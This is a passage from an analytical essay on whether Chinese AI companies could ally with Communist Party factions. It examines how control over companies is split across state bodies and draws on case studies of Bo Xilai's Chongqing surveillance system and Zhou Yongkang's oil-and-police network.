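# Chinese AI companies and Communist Party factions: the risk of an alliance

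## Who holds the state's power over a company, and what a faction is

The Chinese Communist Party runs China by directing its government, courts, police and army, which together with the Party are called the Party-state. China's leading AI developers, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), are mostly private companies, but they depend on the Party-state for licences, subsidies and the personal freedom of their founders.

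Chinese officials compete for posts, and some have used companies to do so. A company with very powerful AI could in principle help one group of officials defeat another. No such alliance involving an AI company is publicly known, and the usual view of Chinese companies rules one out. Whether that view is sound depends on who holds the state's power over a company.

### The argument that no company can become a rival

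The usual view has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The Party-state can investigate, fine, detain or take over anyone in any company in China.
2. One will directs all of those powers.
3. Therefore no company can become a rival to the Party's leaders, or help anyone else to become one.

Each of these powers is a lever, meaning something an official body can do to a company, such as a detention or a loan. The assumption of unitary leverage is the idea that a single will directs all the levers.

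Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, that the Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector" and tolerates no independent power centres. He writes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political room to refuse a Party request. The legal claim is well supported. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work, and AI rules from 2022 and 2023 give the authorities access to training data and model parameters.

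Recent press reports also fit the first premise. In July 2026, the authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the companies' best models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In April, regulators told several private companies to turn down American investors unless the government approved first, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網.

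The idea that the Party uses its leverage over companies as a single actor gets much less scrutiny. When "the Party" asks a company for something, the request comes from a particular official, such as a minister, a city Party secretary or a police chief. Which official it is hardly matters for Remler's purpose, which is to warn Washington about what Chinese AI can do to the United States, but it matters a great deal in a struggle inside China.

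Weber (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous*, also simplifies by comparing the Party to a single chess player. In his comparison, citizens are the pieces, and AI has moved from describing the board to suggesting moves. But in his own example, the "City Brain" system that Alibaba deployed in Hangzhou in 2016 alerts the local police department to a protest, and that department's chief has superiors who may disagree with each other.

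### Who commands which lever

The main levers over a company lie with quite different bodies.

- The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) investigates Party officials. It shares its staff with a state supervisory commission that can also detain business people in bribery cases, for months and without a lawyer. Pei (2021), in *The CCP’s Domestic Security Taskmaster*, counts it as part of the power base of Xi Jinping, the top leader, along with the army and the domestic security services.
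- The Ministry of Public Security and its local bureaus are the police, and can open a criminal case against a founder. A Party body, the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, supervises them together with the courts, the prosecutors and the paramilitary armed police. Provinces, cities and counties have their own versions of this commission. Pei explains that each one is subordinate to the Party committee at its own level and takes guidance from the commission above.
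- The Ministry of State Security handles counter-espionage and much foreign intelligence. Its bureaus also vet investment projects with foreign money in them and check that holders of data obey security law.
- The People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, which the top leader chairs. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, Remler notes, commercial AI advances are supposed to reach the army.
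- The Cyberspace Administration of China keeps a registry of public AI products and requires a security assessment before launch. The State Administration for Market Regulation enforces competition law. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body, was among the regulators in Bloomberg's account of the American money.
- State investors hold shares. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, read corporate constitutions, contracts and policy documents and found that the state typically owns a minority stake in an AI company. It works through board seats and preferred shares, and founders often go on running the business.
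- Provincial and city Party secretaries are the most senior officials in their territories. The governments under them turn Beijing's AI plans into subsidies, tax breaks, grants and technology parks, and Cheng and Lim found that they have a good deal of discretion in doing so.

Cheng and Lim conclude that the state's relations with AI companies are more negotiated than people usually assume. Their evidence is mostly public documents such as corporate constitutions, which don't record favours, and they acknowledge that it can't capture every channel of influence.

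An event from December 2026 suggests how personal the state's power over a company can be. Reuters, as cited by 鉅亨網, reported that the AI companies StepFun and Infinigence had suspended plans to list in Hong Kong after the fall of Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai, while regulators widened a review of technology investments he had supported. The report shows that support from a city's leader can become a liability once he falls, though it doesn't establish that either company did anything wrong.

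### Local offices with two superiors

A city police bureau answers to both its ministry and the city's Party committee. The Diplomat (2022) gives the Chinese terms for these lines of authority, *tiao* for vertical ones, like the ministry's, and *kuai* for horizontal ones, like the committee's. When the two disagree, the one that appoints the bureau's chief and pays its staff tends to win, and for most local offices that is the Party committee.

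In *The Power Vertical*, Schwarck (2024) shows how this worked in state security. From 1983 until 2000, the local Party committee chose the bureau chief. The ministry could withhold its agreement, but the committee made the final decision. Salaries also came from local budgets. Between 1997 and 2004, one city bureau in Guangxi spent an average of 40.4 million yuan a year on administration and only 1.43 million on operations, the part the ministry covered.

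Local committees suppressed reports that might embarrass them. A city bureau chief in Jiangxi wrote in 1999 that some also believed stronger state security work would scare away foreign and Taiwanese businessmen, and that local officials interfered when the bureaus examined foreign investment projects. So the bureaus became a weaker tool of the national government because the people who controlled them locally wanted the investment.

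The centre, meaning the top leader and the central Party bodies that act in his name, has since taken this lever back. In 2000 it put city bureaus under provincial ones, and around 2016 and 2017 it put the provincial bureaus under the ministry, which now controls their appointments and budgets. This is the best available evidence for unitary leverage, and Schwarck thinks it is probably the most important development in Chinese civilian intelligence since the ministry was founded.

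A sceptic might say Schwarck's own evidence doesn't show that the latest reform ended the problem, because direct documentation of the reform is sparse and local bureaus apparently still accept tasks from local governments.

 

The reform also moves the weak point from the provinces to the ministry. A provincial Party secretary can no longer call off the local state security bureau, but a minister or vice-minister of state security can now order any local bureau in the country to act or to stand down.

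### Fragmented authoritarianism

Political scientists call the wider pattern fragmented authoritarianism, a phrase Brødsgaard traces to a 1988 study by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. In the model, as presented in *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992), authority below the very peak of the system is split among bodies that can't command each other. A ministry and a province hold the same rank, so if a project needs both, they have to negotiate an agreement. The reforms of the 1980s increased this fragmentation by giving local governments money from outside the central budget, which they could spend on their own priorities.

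The model may not hold for the whole state, because the research behind it came overwhelmingly from economic agencies, one of six clusters of bureaucracy that Lieberthal and Lampton distinguish. They knew of no scholar with enough access to the police, state security or local Party secretaries to say much about them, and those offices hold some of the strongest powers over a company. Contributors who studied personnel offices, schools and the army found much less bargaining. No one in the system seriously questioned the top leaders' right to overrule everyone else, though lower officials complied less when the leaders themselves looked hesitant or divided.

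### What a faction is

A faction is a network of officials who owe each other loyalty and favours, and who compete with other networks for posts and power. It depends on particular people, unlike rivalry between ministries. A ministry that stalls another ministry's project is protecting its own authority, and would probably do the same under a different minister.

The definition of a faction used here follows *A Factionalism Model for CCP Politics* (Nathan 1973), which describes a faction as a network of clientelist ties, each between a patron and a client. The patron, a senior figure, protects and promotes the client, who owes loyalty, money or services in return. Clients can recruit followers of their own, so the network grows one pair at a time.

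Nathan used "faction" narrowly. Officials who merely share an opinion don't form one, and a network stops being one if it becomes a formal organisation, where people obey whoever holds the office rather than a particular leader. He thought factions differ in strength largely because of what supports them, such as a region or an institution.

He claimed only to describe consistently what political conflict would be like under certain assumptions. *Prolegomenon to the Study of Informal Groups in CCP Politics* (1976), a reply in the same journal, objected that even "model" was too strong a word for his account. The reply also discusses ties between the formal head of an office and his lieutenants, which make factions hard to identify from outside. A police chief's deputies may follow him out of personal loyalty or because he is their boss, and it is hard to tell which until he loses the job.

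RAND's *The Dynamics of Factions and Consensus in Chinese Politics* finds that officials join factions for the protection that personal relationships offer, even though the Party forbids factions and demands consensus. Scholars disagree about how far such factions survive under Xi.

Nathan was writing about politicians, but his definition can be extended to companies, because a founder or an investor can also become an official's client, or something closer to a partner. The founder or investor brings a factional resource, which is anything a faction can use against its rivals: money, information, armed force or technology.

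### Useful AI and decisive AI

Decisive AI is AI so far ahead of what others have that whoever directs it could settle a struggle for power. Plenty of AI would be useful to a faction without meeting this standard, which requires both the lead and the effect.

The police tools that Weber describes, such as software that searches camera footage or an agent that telephones activists after a protest, would help a police chief watch people, including his rivals. But those rivals could buy something similar from another supplier. Remler assesses seven Chinese developers with strong systems, and many of their models have open weights, which means that anyone can download and run them. A faction that won over one of these companies would therefore gain little that its enemies couldn't get elsewhere.

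That balance partly depends on companies continuing to publish their models. Limits on foreign access, like those the authorities discussed in July 2026, would be hard to combine with open release, and domestic rivals couldn't download a closed model either. Even so, no publicly known Chinese system is decisive in this sense. The historical cases involve money, wiretaps, surveillance and shares, so they are evidence about how officials and companies strike bargains, but only indirect evidence about how decisive AI would affect such a bargain.

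### Where unitary leverage can fail

An official can shield a company by keeping the state from using a power it still legally holds. The Jiangxi complaint describes a mild case, in which local leaders protected investment projects for the sake of growth. A patron who takes money from the company has a stronger motive and can use the same means. He may appoint the investigators, control their budget, or sit on the committee that receives their reports.

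The opposite danger is that an official uses state power against his rivals with the company's help. According to Dui Hua, a human rights organisation, local Party organisations after 2002 commonly put the same person in charge of both the police and the committee that oversees police, prosecutors and courts. That person could open a case and then coordinate how prosecutors and courts handled it. Pei reports that the practice gradually faded under Xi. Where it exists, a company that supplies the police chief with data or surveillance equipment is helping one official use state power rather than escaping that power itself.

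Divisions among leaders can also delay action, even without corruption. A study of officials' retirement in Lieberthal and Lampton's volume found that middle-ranking administrators didn't carry out ambivalent policies. A regulator who hears that one leader wants an AI company punished and another wants it promoted has a similar reason to wait. A few months' delay would do the centre little harm with most companies, but in the hypothetical case of a company close to decisive AI, it might do a lot.

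The centre can counter all this by purging officials, which here means removing them by investigation, expulsion or trial, whatever the stated reason. Pei cites figures from a 2021 campaign in the police, courts and related offices. By the campaign's own count, 12,576 police officers turned themselves in and 72,312 officers were punished in under four months. The totals suggest that the centre's power extends very far and that a great many officers had been breaking its rules, but they don't separate petty offences from serious ones, or corruption from disloyalty.

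So the existence of the levers can't settle the matter, and the record of particular alliances has to. Four questions make those cases comparable:

1. What did the company or technologist supply? An official can replace a source of money fairly easily, but perhaps not the one engineer who understands a surveillance system.
2. What did the official supply? Protection from an investigation is a different service from an investigation of somebody else.
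3. How did the centre find out? Detection by routine supervision would support unitary leverage. A defection, or a quarrel between the partners, would suggest that the centre got lucky.
4. How long did the arrangement last? If the centre usually breaks such alliances within weeks, they have little time to decide anything, and if they run for years before anyone intervenes, the threat of eventual punishment is much weaker protection.

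## Bo Xilai and the Chongqing surveillance system, 2007 to 2012

In November 2007 the Party sent Bo Xilai to run Chongqing, a south-western municipality of about 31 million people with the rank of a province. Bo, the son of a revolutionary leader, had been mayor of the port city of Dalian, governor of Liaoning province, and minister of commerce. He sat on the Politburo, the Party's 25-member leadership, and seemed likely to join its Standing Committee, the small group at the top, in 2012. He fell from power a few months before that could happen, after his police chief fled to an American consulate.

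According to unnamed Party insiders, Bo's police had also been tapping the phones of national leaders. If that is true, a local official used the state's surveillance tools against the central leadership. The case is less informative about companies, because those that equipped Chongqing seem to have done so as ordinary business.

### The anti-crime campaign

Bo brought in Wang Lijun, a policeman he knew from Liaoning. Wang was deputy head of Chongqing's police by September 2008 and head by the following April. In 2009 the two men began a campaign against organised crime. By the time it ended in 2011, the police had arrested 4,781 people, including six district police chiefs and Wen Qiang, a former deputy head of the city's force. These arrests removed part of the old police leadership, which probably made the force easier for a newcomer to control.

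*Leader's Fall in China Put Allies in Peril* (Wong and Ansfield, 2012) describes the campaign as an attack on private entrepreneurs and Bo's enemies as well as on gangs. Its main sources are company records and six unnamed people linked to Bo's circle. It reports that the founder of the motorcycle maker Lifan feared arrest and arranged a banquet with Yu Junshi, a former military intelligence officer who worked as a fixer for Bo's family. A friend of the banquet's organiser said, "All the bosses needed protection."

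Some of the convictions later looked doubtful. ChinaFile's *In Bo Xilai’s City, a Legacy of Backstabbing* describes a legal process that might clear the name of Li Zhuang, a Beijing defence lawyer caught up in the campaign, and overturn several verdicts.

Bo could watch people through the local police, without the Ministry of State Security. *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei, 2024) explains that the police ministry's political security bureau and its local equivalents do most of China's domestic political spying. State security plays a secondary part and concentrates on ethnic minorities and people with suspected foreign connections. A Party secretary who controls the local police therefore controls the main instrument of political surveillance in his territory.

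### The bugging system and Fang Binxing

*Ousted Chinese Leader Is Said to Have Spied on Other Top Officials* (Ansfield and Johnson, 2012), a New York Times report, gives the fullest account of the bugging. Nearly a dozen people with Party ties confirmed the bugging, all anonymously. According to the report, Wang designed the system and the state paid for it, ostensibly to fight crime and keep order. An official at a central government media outlet called it a "comprehensive package bugging system covering telecommunications to the Internet".

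Two named sources support part of this, though both had reason to dislike Bo and neither's story involves a national leader. Li Jun, a property developer who fled abroad, recalled that he and other businessmen passed each other written notes, took the batteries out of their phones and stocked up on unregistered SIM cards. Li Zhuang said that the Chongqing police caught him on the outskirts of Beijing, about 900 miles away, after he called a client's wife and arranged to meet her at a hospital. His arrest is consistent with an intercepted call, but an informer could also have told the police where he would be.

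Bo and Wang also enlisted outside specialists. Ansfield and Johnson name one, Fang Binxing, a computer scientist who was then president of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. People often call him the father of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, because he oversaw the development of its filtering technology. Chinese state media reported that Fang advised Chongqing on a cloud-based police information centre, and in late 2011 his university made Wang a visiting professor.

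Those facts show that Fang, a leading engineer, had a working relationship with a police chief. Ansfield and Johnson don't allege that he knew about taps on national leaders, and the facts don't establish it. The connection didn't end his career, and in 2019 he helped found a school of cyber science at the Harbin Institute of Technology.

### The companies that supplied the cameras

Chongqing was also building a huge network of video cameras, and its main supplier was Hikvision, a camera maker in Hangzhou. According to a stock exchange filing Hikvision made in November 2010, its ultimate owner, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), signed a framework agreement with the city government on 22 November and gave Hikvision the main role in the work. The plan was for about 80,000 new cameras, upgrades to another 15,000, and a platform able to handle at least 500,000.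 Video would go to a city police centre, 42 district and county centres and 804 police stations. Other departments could also use it, for example to manage traffic or emergencies.

The financing worked like a loan to the city. Hikvision's project company would pay for construction, with at least 35 per cent from its own funds and the rest from banks. The city would then buy the finished system over about two years for roughly 5 billion yuan. Hikvision planned to commit 1.75 billion yuan left over from its stock market listing and to charge the city interest on it. The company hoped the project would give it experience and serve as a model to win orders elsewhere, but it warned shareholders that the city might pay late. The contracts had grown to 7.7 billion yuan (1.2 billion dollars) by October 2011, according to SDM's *Contract Value of Hikvision's Chongqing Safe City Program Reaches 1.2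 Billion*.

American firms sought contracts for the system. Chao and Clark (2011) reported in *Cisco Poised To Help China Keep An Eye On Its Citizens* that Hikvision had brought in Cisco to supply networking equipment, that Hewlett-Packard expected to bid, and that the software maker Intergraph had bid through Cisco. It was unclear whether any of these deals were final. A Hewlett-Packard executive said of the buyers, "We take them at their word as to the usage." Cisco said it had declined an offer to supply cameras and surveillance software, and was proposing to sell only the standard routers and switches it sold everywhere.

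None of this looks like an alliance with Bo against the centre. CETC, which belongs to the central government, was equipping Bo's police not long before the centre removed him, and presumably nobody at the company thought of that as taking sides.

The cameras probably had little to do with the phone taps either. Their construction was due to take two to three years from late 2010, and prosecutors later said Wang's illegal surveillance began in 2010. The press reports and trial accounts don't name the supplier of the interception equipment. It could have been a private firm, a state institute or the police's own engineers.

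### Xu Ming's money

Xu Ming, one of the businessmen closest to Bo, supplied money and property. He owned the Dalian Shide conglomerate, and Forbes ranked him as China's eighth-richest person in 2005. Wong and Ansfield trace his rise to the 1990s, when he won contracts from local officials, including a lucrative one for window frames while Bo was mayor of Dalian.

Xinhua's *Bo Xilai gets life in prison* (2013) reports that the court found Bo took bribes worth 20.44 million yuan (about 3.3 million dollars) between 1999 and 2012. Xu gave 19.33 million yuan of this, in money and property that went to Bo's wife and son with Bo's knowledge. In return, Bo helped Xu with a bid for a petrochemical project and with a sightseeing balloon shaped like a football. The court rejected an allegation involving a further 1.34 million yuan in air tickets for lack of evidence.

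Xu also paid the police chief, Wang Lijun. According to Xinhua's *Details of the trials of Wang Lijun* (2012), Xu bought two Beijing apartments for Wang's family in April 2009 for 2.85 million yuan and put them in the name of Wang's father-in-law. In July, Wang ordered the release of three detainees at Xu's request. Yu Junshi, the fixer, paid 200,000 yuan in rent for Wang's villa and got one detainee released. Detention is among the state's strongest means of control over business people, and in this case a businessman paid the official in charge of it to release detainees.

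Xu also profited in Chongqing. Soon after the campaign began, he and another old associate of Bo's, the former banker Ma Biao, set up companies there that bought at least 123 acres of land, according to company records and Chinese press reports that Wong and Ansfield cite. But neither the court findings nor the press accounts connect Xu to the surveillance system.

### The call of August 2011

In August 2011 Ma Wen, the minister of supervision and a senior anti-corruption official, was visiting Chongqing. She spoke to Hu Jintao, then China's top leader, over a high-security landline from the state guesthouse. Ansfield and Johnson report that the Chongqing police tapped the call on Bo's orders and that "special devices" detected the tap. They don't explain how the devices worked or where they were. They also don't know what Ma and Hu discussed, but they think it was probably nothing vital,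 because officials trust phones so little that they pass on important information in person or in writing.

Ma Wen may have been the real target. An official who fears an investigation has an obvious reason to listen to a visiting investigator, and a tap on her line would also pick up the people she talks to. Ansfield and Johnson themselves leave open whether Bo meant to tap Hu.

Weaker evidence suggests that the wiretapping was more widespread. Two journalists told Ansfield and Johnson that operatives were also caught listening to a conversation between Hu's office and Liu Guanglei, Wang's predecessor as police chief. A political analyst said that Bo had tried to tap nearly every senior leader who visited, even Zhou Yongkang, the security chief who reportedly backed him. The analyst was citing a colonel he had recently dined with, so the newspaper heard that claim third-hand.

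The centre responded by investigating Wang. Central security and disciplinary officials questioned him over the following months, and Bo reportedly tried to blame him. By early 2012, according to the same analyst, the CCDI had up to four teams in Chongqing, two of them undercover. They were also investigating a police bribery case in a Liaoning city where Wang had once been police chief.

According to a Party academic with ties to Bo, Wang had meanwhile sent the CCDI two complaints, one anonymous and one signed, accusing Bo of ordering wiretaps on central leaders. The CCDI rejected both. The dates of the complaints are unclear, so the CCDI may or may not have known about the August call when it rejected them.

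### From the murder to Bo's removal

The court found that Bo's wife, Gu Kailai, and an accomplice poisoned Neil Heywood, a British business associate of hers, in a Chongqing hotel on 13 November 2011. Gu confessed at her own trial to the murder, which followed a dispute over money.

Wang helped cover up Heywood's murder. According to the Chinese text of Xinhua's trial report, he gave the case to Guo Weiguo, a deputy chief close to Gu, without telling Guo about a recording that implicated her. On 16 November Guo and three other officers concluded that Heywood had died suddenly after drinking, and Wang didn't object. Wang later admitted that he had put his own interests first and hadn't wanted to face the case. South China Morning Post's *The rise and fall of Chongqing police chief Wang Lijun* adds that Heywood was cremated on 18 November without an autopsy.

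Then Wang and Gu fell out because she tried to destroy the evidence against her. In late December Wang learned that four of his aides had been illegally detained, which in Chinese politics often means that their boss is next.

On 28 January 2012, Wang told Bo that Gu was the suspect. Bo accused him of framing her and slapped him, according to the court. Xu Ming, Ma Biao and Yu Junshi flew to Chongqing to make peace between the two men. Yu spent a night with Wang at police headquarters, but the attempt failed. On 2 February the city announced that Wang was no longer police chief. The court later found that Bo had broken Party procedures in removing him.

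Wang drove to the US consulate in Chengdu, in neighbouring Sichuan, on 6 February. He told American diplomats about the murder, but apparently not about the wiretaps, which would have incriminated him as well. He stayed for over 30 hours. According to ABC News' *Bo Xilai's Top Cop Gets 15 Years. Is Bo Next?* (2012), the American and Chinese accounts agree that he left voluntarily and surrendered to the Beijing authorities.

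Bo approved a public statement that Wang was having "vacation-style treatment", and a plan to have a hospital falsely diagnose Wang with mental illness. For a few weeks it seemed that Bo might survive politically. Xu, Ma and Yu had fled to Australia after the consulate visit, but came back about ten days later because they thought Bo had avoided serious trouble. The Party removed him as Chongqing's leader on 15 March, and the police detained all three men at around the same time.

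### What the trials left out

A court in Chengdu tried Wang in September 2012 and sentenced him to 15 years for defection, abuse of power, bribe-taking and bending the law for selfish ends. Beijing Review (2012) states that the judges heard the defection and abuse-of-power charges in closed session because they involved state secrets. The surveillance was part of the abuse-of-power case. Radio Free Asia's *Wang Gets 15 Years* (2012) notes that the only account of the trial is the one the court released through Xinhua.

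Bo went on trial in 2013 and denied every charge. The court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery, 15 years for embezzling 5 million yuan of public money and seven years for abuse of power, according to *China's Fallen Political Star Bo Xilai Gets Life in Jail*. A higher court rejected his appeal that October. The abuse-of-power findings covered only his treatment of Wang and the Heywood case, not the anti-crime campaign or the wiretaps.

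| | Unnamed sources in Ansfield and Johnson | Prosecutors and courts, as Xinhua reported them |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Hu and other visiting leaders, crime suspects, and eventually Bo and Gu | "A number of people" from 2010 onwards, with no names |
| Responsibility | Bo gave orders and Wang carried them out | Wang acted without approval or forged the approval documents |
| Wang Pengfei, a police officer whom Bo had interrogated | Wang Lijun's wiretapping specialist from Liaoning | Former head of the police technical reconnaissance corps, involved in the Heywood case |
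| Accusation against Bo | A preliminary Party indictment accused him of collecting evidence on other leaders | No surveillance charge |

"Technical reconnaissance" is the official term for covert methods such as phone tapping, so the trial confirms that Chongqing's police chief ran illegal surveillance. The official description of Wang Pengfei's old job also matches what the newspaper's sources had said about him five months earlier. Together, these are decent corroboration for the bugging in general, but not for the taps on Hu. Jamaica Observer's *China hints at lenient sentence for former cop* (2012), a wire report, described "huge holes" in the official story, including whom the police chief had spied on and why.

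The reported tap on Hu's call is plausible but unproven. Its absence from Bo's trial is probably only weak evidence against it, because Ansfield and Johnson had reported in April 2012 that the charges were unlikely to mention wiretapping, which Party officials thought would be too damaging to publicize. But the trial would also have omitted the wiretapping if it had never happened. The anonymous sources spoke after Bo's removal, when his opponents had strong reason to make him look disloyal, and *Chinese politician Bo Xilai gets life sentence* (Jamaica Observer, 2013) notes that many observers saw his prosecution as political. Other outlets, such as PBS NewsHour in *Ousted Leader Bo Xilai Reported to Have Wiretapped China's President*, repeated the New York Times report without adding sources of their own.

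### How much the system helped Bo

Even if the New York Times account is entirely right, the Chongqing surveillance system was useful to Bo but far from decisive. By that account, Bo learned from the taps what other leaders thought of him, which could help him seek promotion, but he couldn't use them to make anyone promote him. The leaders could easily protect themselves by not saying anything important on the phone, and the central authorities had equipment that could detect a tap. Once they detected one, the leaders had a new reason to distrust Bo.

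The system also depended on people who could turn against Bo. In an interview with Cheung (2024), Pei argues that China's surveillance relies more on informers and state employees than on advanced technology. In Chongqing the crucial employee was Wang, who knew whom the police had tapped and held the recording that implicated Gu. According to Ansfield and Johnson's sources, Wang had also tapped Bo and Gu, and Bo's discovery brought his tension with Wang to a head. Bo could dismiss Wang, but Wang would still have the information. If software did more of the listening and sorting, a patron would have fewer such people to fear.

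A defender of unitary leverage could fairly say that the centre won quickly. It removed Bo less than six weeks after Wang's flight, no company or police unit is known to have resisted, and Bo's richest friends left the country.

The earlier years fit that view less well. According to the court, Bo took Xu's money from 1999 onwards, and he rose from mayor to Politburo member during that time. Wang's illegal surveillance went on for over a year before the August call. Bo kept his post for seven months after the centre reportedly caught Chongqing listening to China's top leader. The investigators already in the city might eventually have brought him down, but a murder, a quarrel and his police chief's flight to the Americans exposed him first.

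Xu had tied part of his fortune to Bo personally, so he flew in to save Bo and lost his freedom when Bo fell from power. Hikvision had less at stake because its project was for the city, which would still need the cameras under the next Party secretary.

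## Zhou Yongkang's network of oil companies, police and businessmen

Zhou Yongkang oversaw China's police, prosecutors and courts from 2007 to 2012 as a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. He had previously spent three decades in the oil industry, and his followers ran the country's biggest oil company during those years in office. In June 2015 a court in Tianjin sentenced him to life in prison. At the time, he was the highest-ranking official in the Party's history to go to prison for corruption.

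Zhou had influence over the whole country's police, whereas Bo Xilai had the police of one municipality and a rich friend in private business. Zhou also had influence over China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), a group with more than 1.6 million employees. Because the state owns CNPC, the case also bears on whether owning a company gives the centre control of it.

### How Zhou kept hold of the oil industry

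Zhou, a geophysical engineer, began work in the north-eastern oilfields in 1967 and rose to head CNPC in 1996. He left in 1998 to become minister of land and resources. He became Party secretary of Sichuan, a large south-western province, in 2000 and minister of public security in December 2002. He joined the Standing Committee in October 2007 and took over the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission.

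Zhou left CNPC more than four years before he became police minister, so he never formally ran the oil company and the police at the same time. He kept his influence at CNPC through people who owed him their careers.

The most important was Jiang Jiemin, who ran both CNPC and its listed subsidiary PetroChina from 2007 to 2013. *Xi Jinping: Behind the purge of China's oil firms* (2014), a Reuters investigation published by the Christian Science Monitor, describes a banquet for oil veterans before the Party congress of November 2012. According to an executive who was there, Jiang kept calling Zhou "the leader" and urged the guests to accept the leadership of the Central Committee and of Zhou.

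In Sichuan, Zhou installed his secretary Guo Yongxiang, who later became vice-governor. Another ally, Li Chuncheng, rose from vice-mayor of Chengdu, the provincial capital, to deputy Party secretary of the province. The court that convicted Li dated his first bribes to 1999, so he was probably a local official who became Zhou's ally rather than someone Zhou brought to Sichuan. Luo and Du (2015), in *Allies of disgraced security chief are imprisoned*, report the court's finding that Li did favours at Zhou's request from 2001 until 2011, nine years after Zhou left the province in 2002.

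Li Dongsheng became a vice-minister of public security in 2009, while Zhou headed the commission that oversaw the ministry. Li had worked at state television for 22 years and had no experience of law enforcement, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former top Chinese police official and Zhou Yongkang ally jailed*. The ministry may have wanted someone who understood the media, since Li had also been a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. But with no supporters in the police, he would also have depended heavily on whoever got him the job.

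### What CNPC did for Zhou

CNPC could offer provincial leaders refineries, a much bigger inducement than a bribe. A person with ties to the leadership told Reuters that Jiang approved refineries in several provinces, and that their governments became loyal to Zhou in return for the jobs and growth.

Reuters' source on the refineries didn't identify specific deals, but one likely example is a $6 billion refinery and petrochemical plant at Pengzhou, near Chengdu, which CNPC decided to build in 2008. The area is prone to earthquakes and far from ports and major oilfields, and a CNPC official thought Jiang had backed the plant to please political leaders. But some industry analysts pointed out that the south-west had very little refining capacity, so there was also a commercial case for the plant.

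CNPC's money served a more directly factional purpose after a car crash in Beijing in March 2012. The son of Ling Jihua, a top aide to Hu Jintao, was driving a Ferrari with two passengers. He and one passenger, a woman, died, and the other was injured. Three sources with ties to the leadership told Reuters that Jiang, at Zhou's request, paid millions of yuan to the woman's family and to the survivor to keep them quiet. They said Zhou wanted influence over Ling.

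If so, Zhou used a state company's money to gain a hold over the top leader's office. But all three sources said investigators or senior officials had briefed them, so their accounts may not be independent. The CCDI didn't mention the crash when it expelled Jiang from the Party.

Zhou's relatives and their friends also profited from CNPC. Caixin's *Zhou Bin* (2014) describes a company that Zhou's eldest son chaired, with registered capital of only 5 million yuan. By its own account, the company was responsible for building and managing 8,000 CNPC petrol stations, 40 per cent of the total.

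Cao Yongzheng, a celebrity fortune teller close to Zhou Bin, got an even more generous deal. ChinaFile's *Graft Inquiry at CNPC Uncovers Shady Deal* reports that his company, Niandai Energy, received 88 per cent of the revenue from the Wangtai block of CNPC's Changqing oilfield. The block had 310 wells and produced up to 150,000 tons a year, worth about 700 million yuan.

A partner normally earns such a share by paying for exploration and equipment. A source said Niandai had not paid for anything, because Wangtai was already producing oil. Instead, the two sides set the contract's start date a year early and counted the revenue Niandai would have received in that year as its investment. CNPC employees did nearly all the work.

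Judging by the court's figures, business of this kind seems to have mattered much more than cash. South China Morning Post's *China ex-security chief Zhou Yongkang sentenced to life in prison* reports that Zhou and his family took 129.7 million yuan in bribes, of which Jiang gave Zhou only 731,100 yuan. The court found that Zhou got Jiang and Li Chuncheng to steer more than 2.13 billion yuan in illegal gains to his son and other businessmen, which cost the economy 1.48 billion yuan.

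In return, Jiang had a powerful friend. In March 2013 Jiang was promoted to head the commission that oversees China's biggest state-owned companies.

### Liu Han and his protectors

Liu Han was a private businessman in Sichuan. His Hanlong Group worked in mining, property and power, and a Chinese rich list put his fortune at 16 billion yuan in 2013. He also served three terms on the province's political advisory body. Prosecutors said that he and his brother Liu Wei had run a mafia-style gang since 1993.

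Liu's ties to the Zhou family went through Zhou Bin. In 2003, according to ChinaFile's *Sichuan Tycoon Charged with Murder Linked to Ex-Top Security Czar’s Son*, Liu paid Zhou Bin 20 million yuan for a tourism property. A former employee of Liu's thought it was worth only a few million and said the deal helped maintain the relationship. Two years later, the provincial planning body ruled on environmental grounds that Liu couldn't own all of a new power company. Zhou Bin took a 20 per cent stake and then gave it back to Liu for free.

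The evidence that anyone shielded Liu from the police is less specific. Police had wanted his brother since 2009 over the murder of three people, and prosecutors said Liu helped him flee. Xinhua wrote that Liu had sought "an ever-more powerful 'umbrella'", the usual Chinese term for officials who protect criminals. But the gang's crimes began seven years before Zhou came to Sichuan, so in those years Liu must have had other protectors or been very lucky. Radio Free Asia's *China Executes Mining Tycoon For Running a 'Mafia-Like Organization'* notes that state media didn't connect Liu's case to Zhou's.

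Police in Beijing put Liu under house arrest in March 2013, and the Ministry of Public Security sent his case to prosecutors in Hubei, outside Sichuan. A Hubei court convicted him and about 35 others in May 2014. The authorities executed Liu, his brother and three associates on 9 February 2015. UPI's *China executes billionaire mining tycoon* (2015) reports that Hanlong also had to pay a 300 million yuan fine.

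### How the centre took the network apart

Xi Jinping became the Party's leader in November 2012, at the congress where Zhou retired. Xi's ally Wang Qishan took over the CCDI and gave it more investigators. Xi could then use the CCDI, which didn't answer to Zhou's old commission, to attack Zhou's network from outside.

The first known arrests were in Sichuan. Investigators then moved on to oil and the police, and reached Zhou himself last.

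| Detained or under investigation | Person | Position | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Li Chuncheng | Deputy Party secretary of Sichuan | 13 years |
| March 2013 | Liu Han | Chairman of Hanlong | Death |
| June 2013 | Guo Yongxiang | Former vice-governor of Sichuan | 20 years |
| August 2013 | Wang Yongchun | Vice-president of CNPC | 20 years |
| September 2013 | Jiang Jiemin | Head of the state-assets commission, formerly of CNPC | 16 years |
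| December 2013 | Li Dongsheng | Vice-minister of public security | 15 years |
| Late 2013, announced July 2014 | Zhou Yongkang | Retired | Life |

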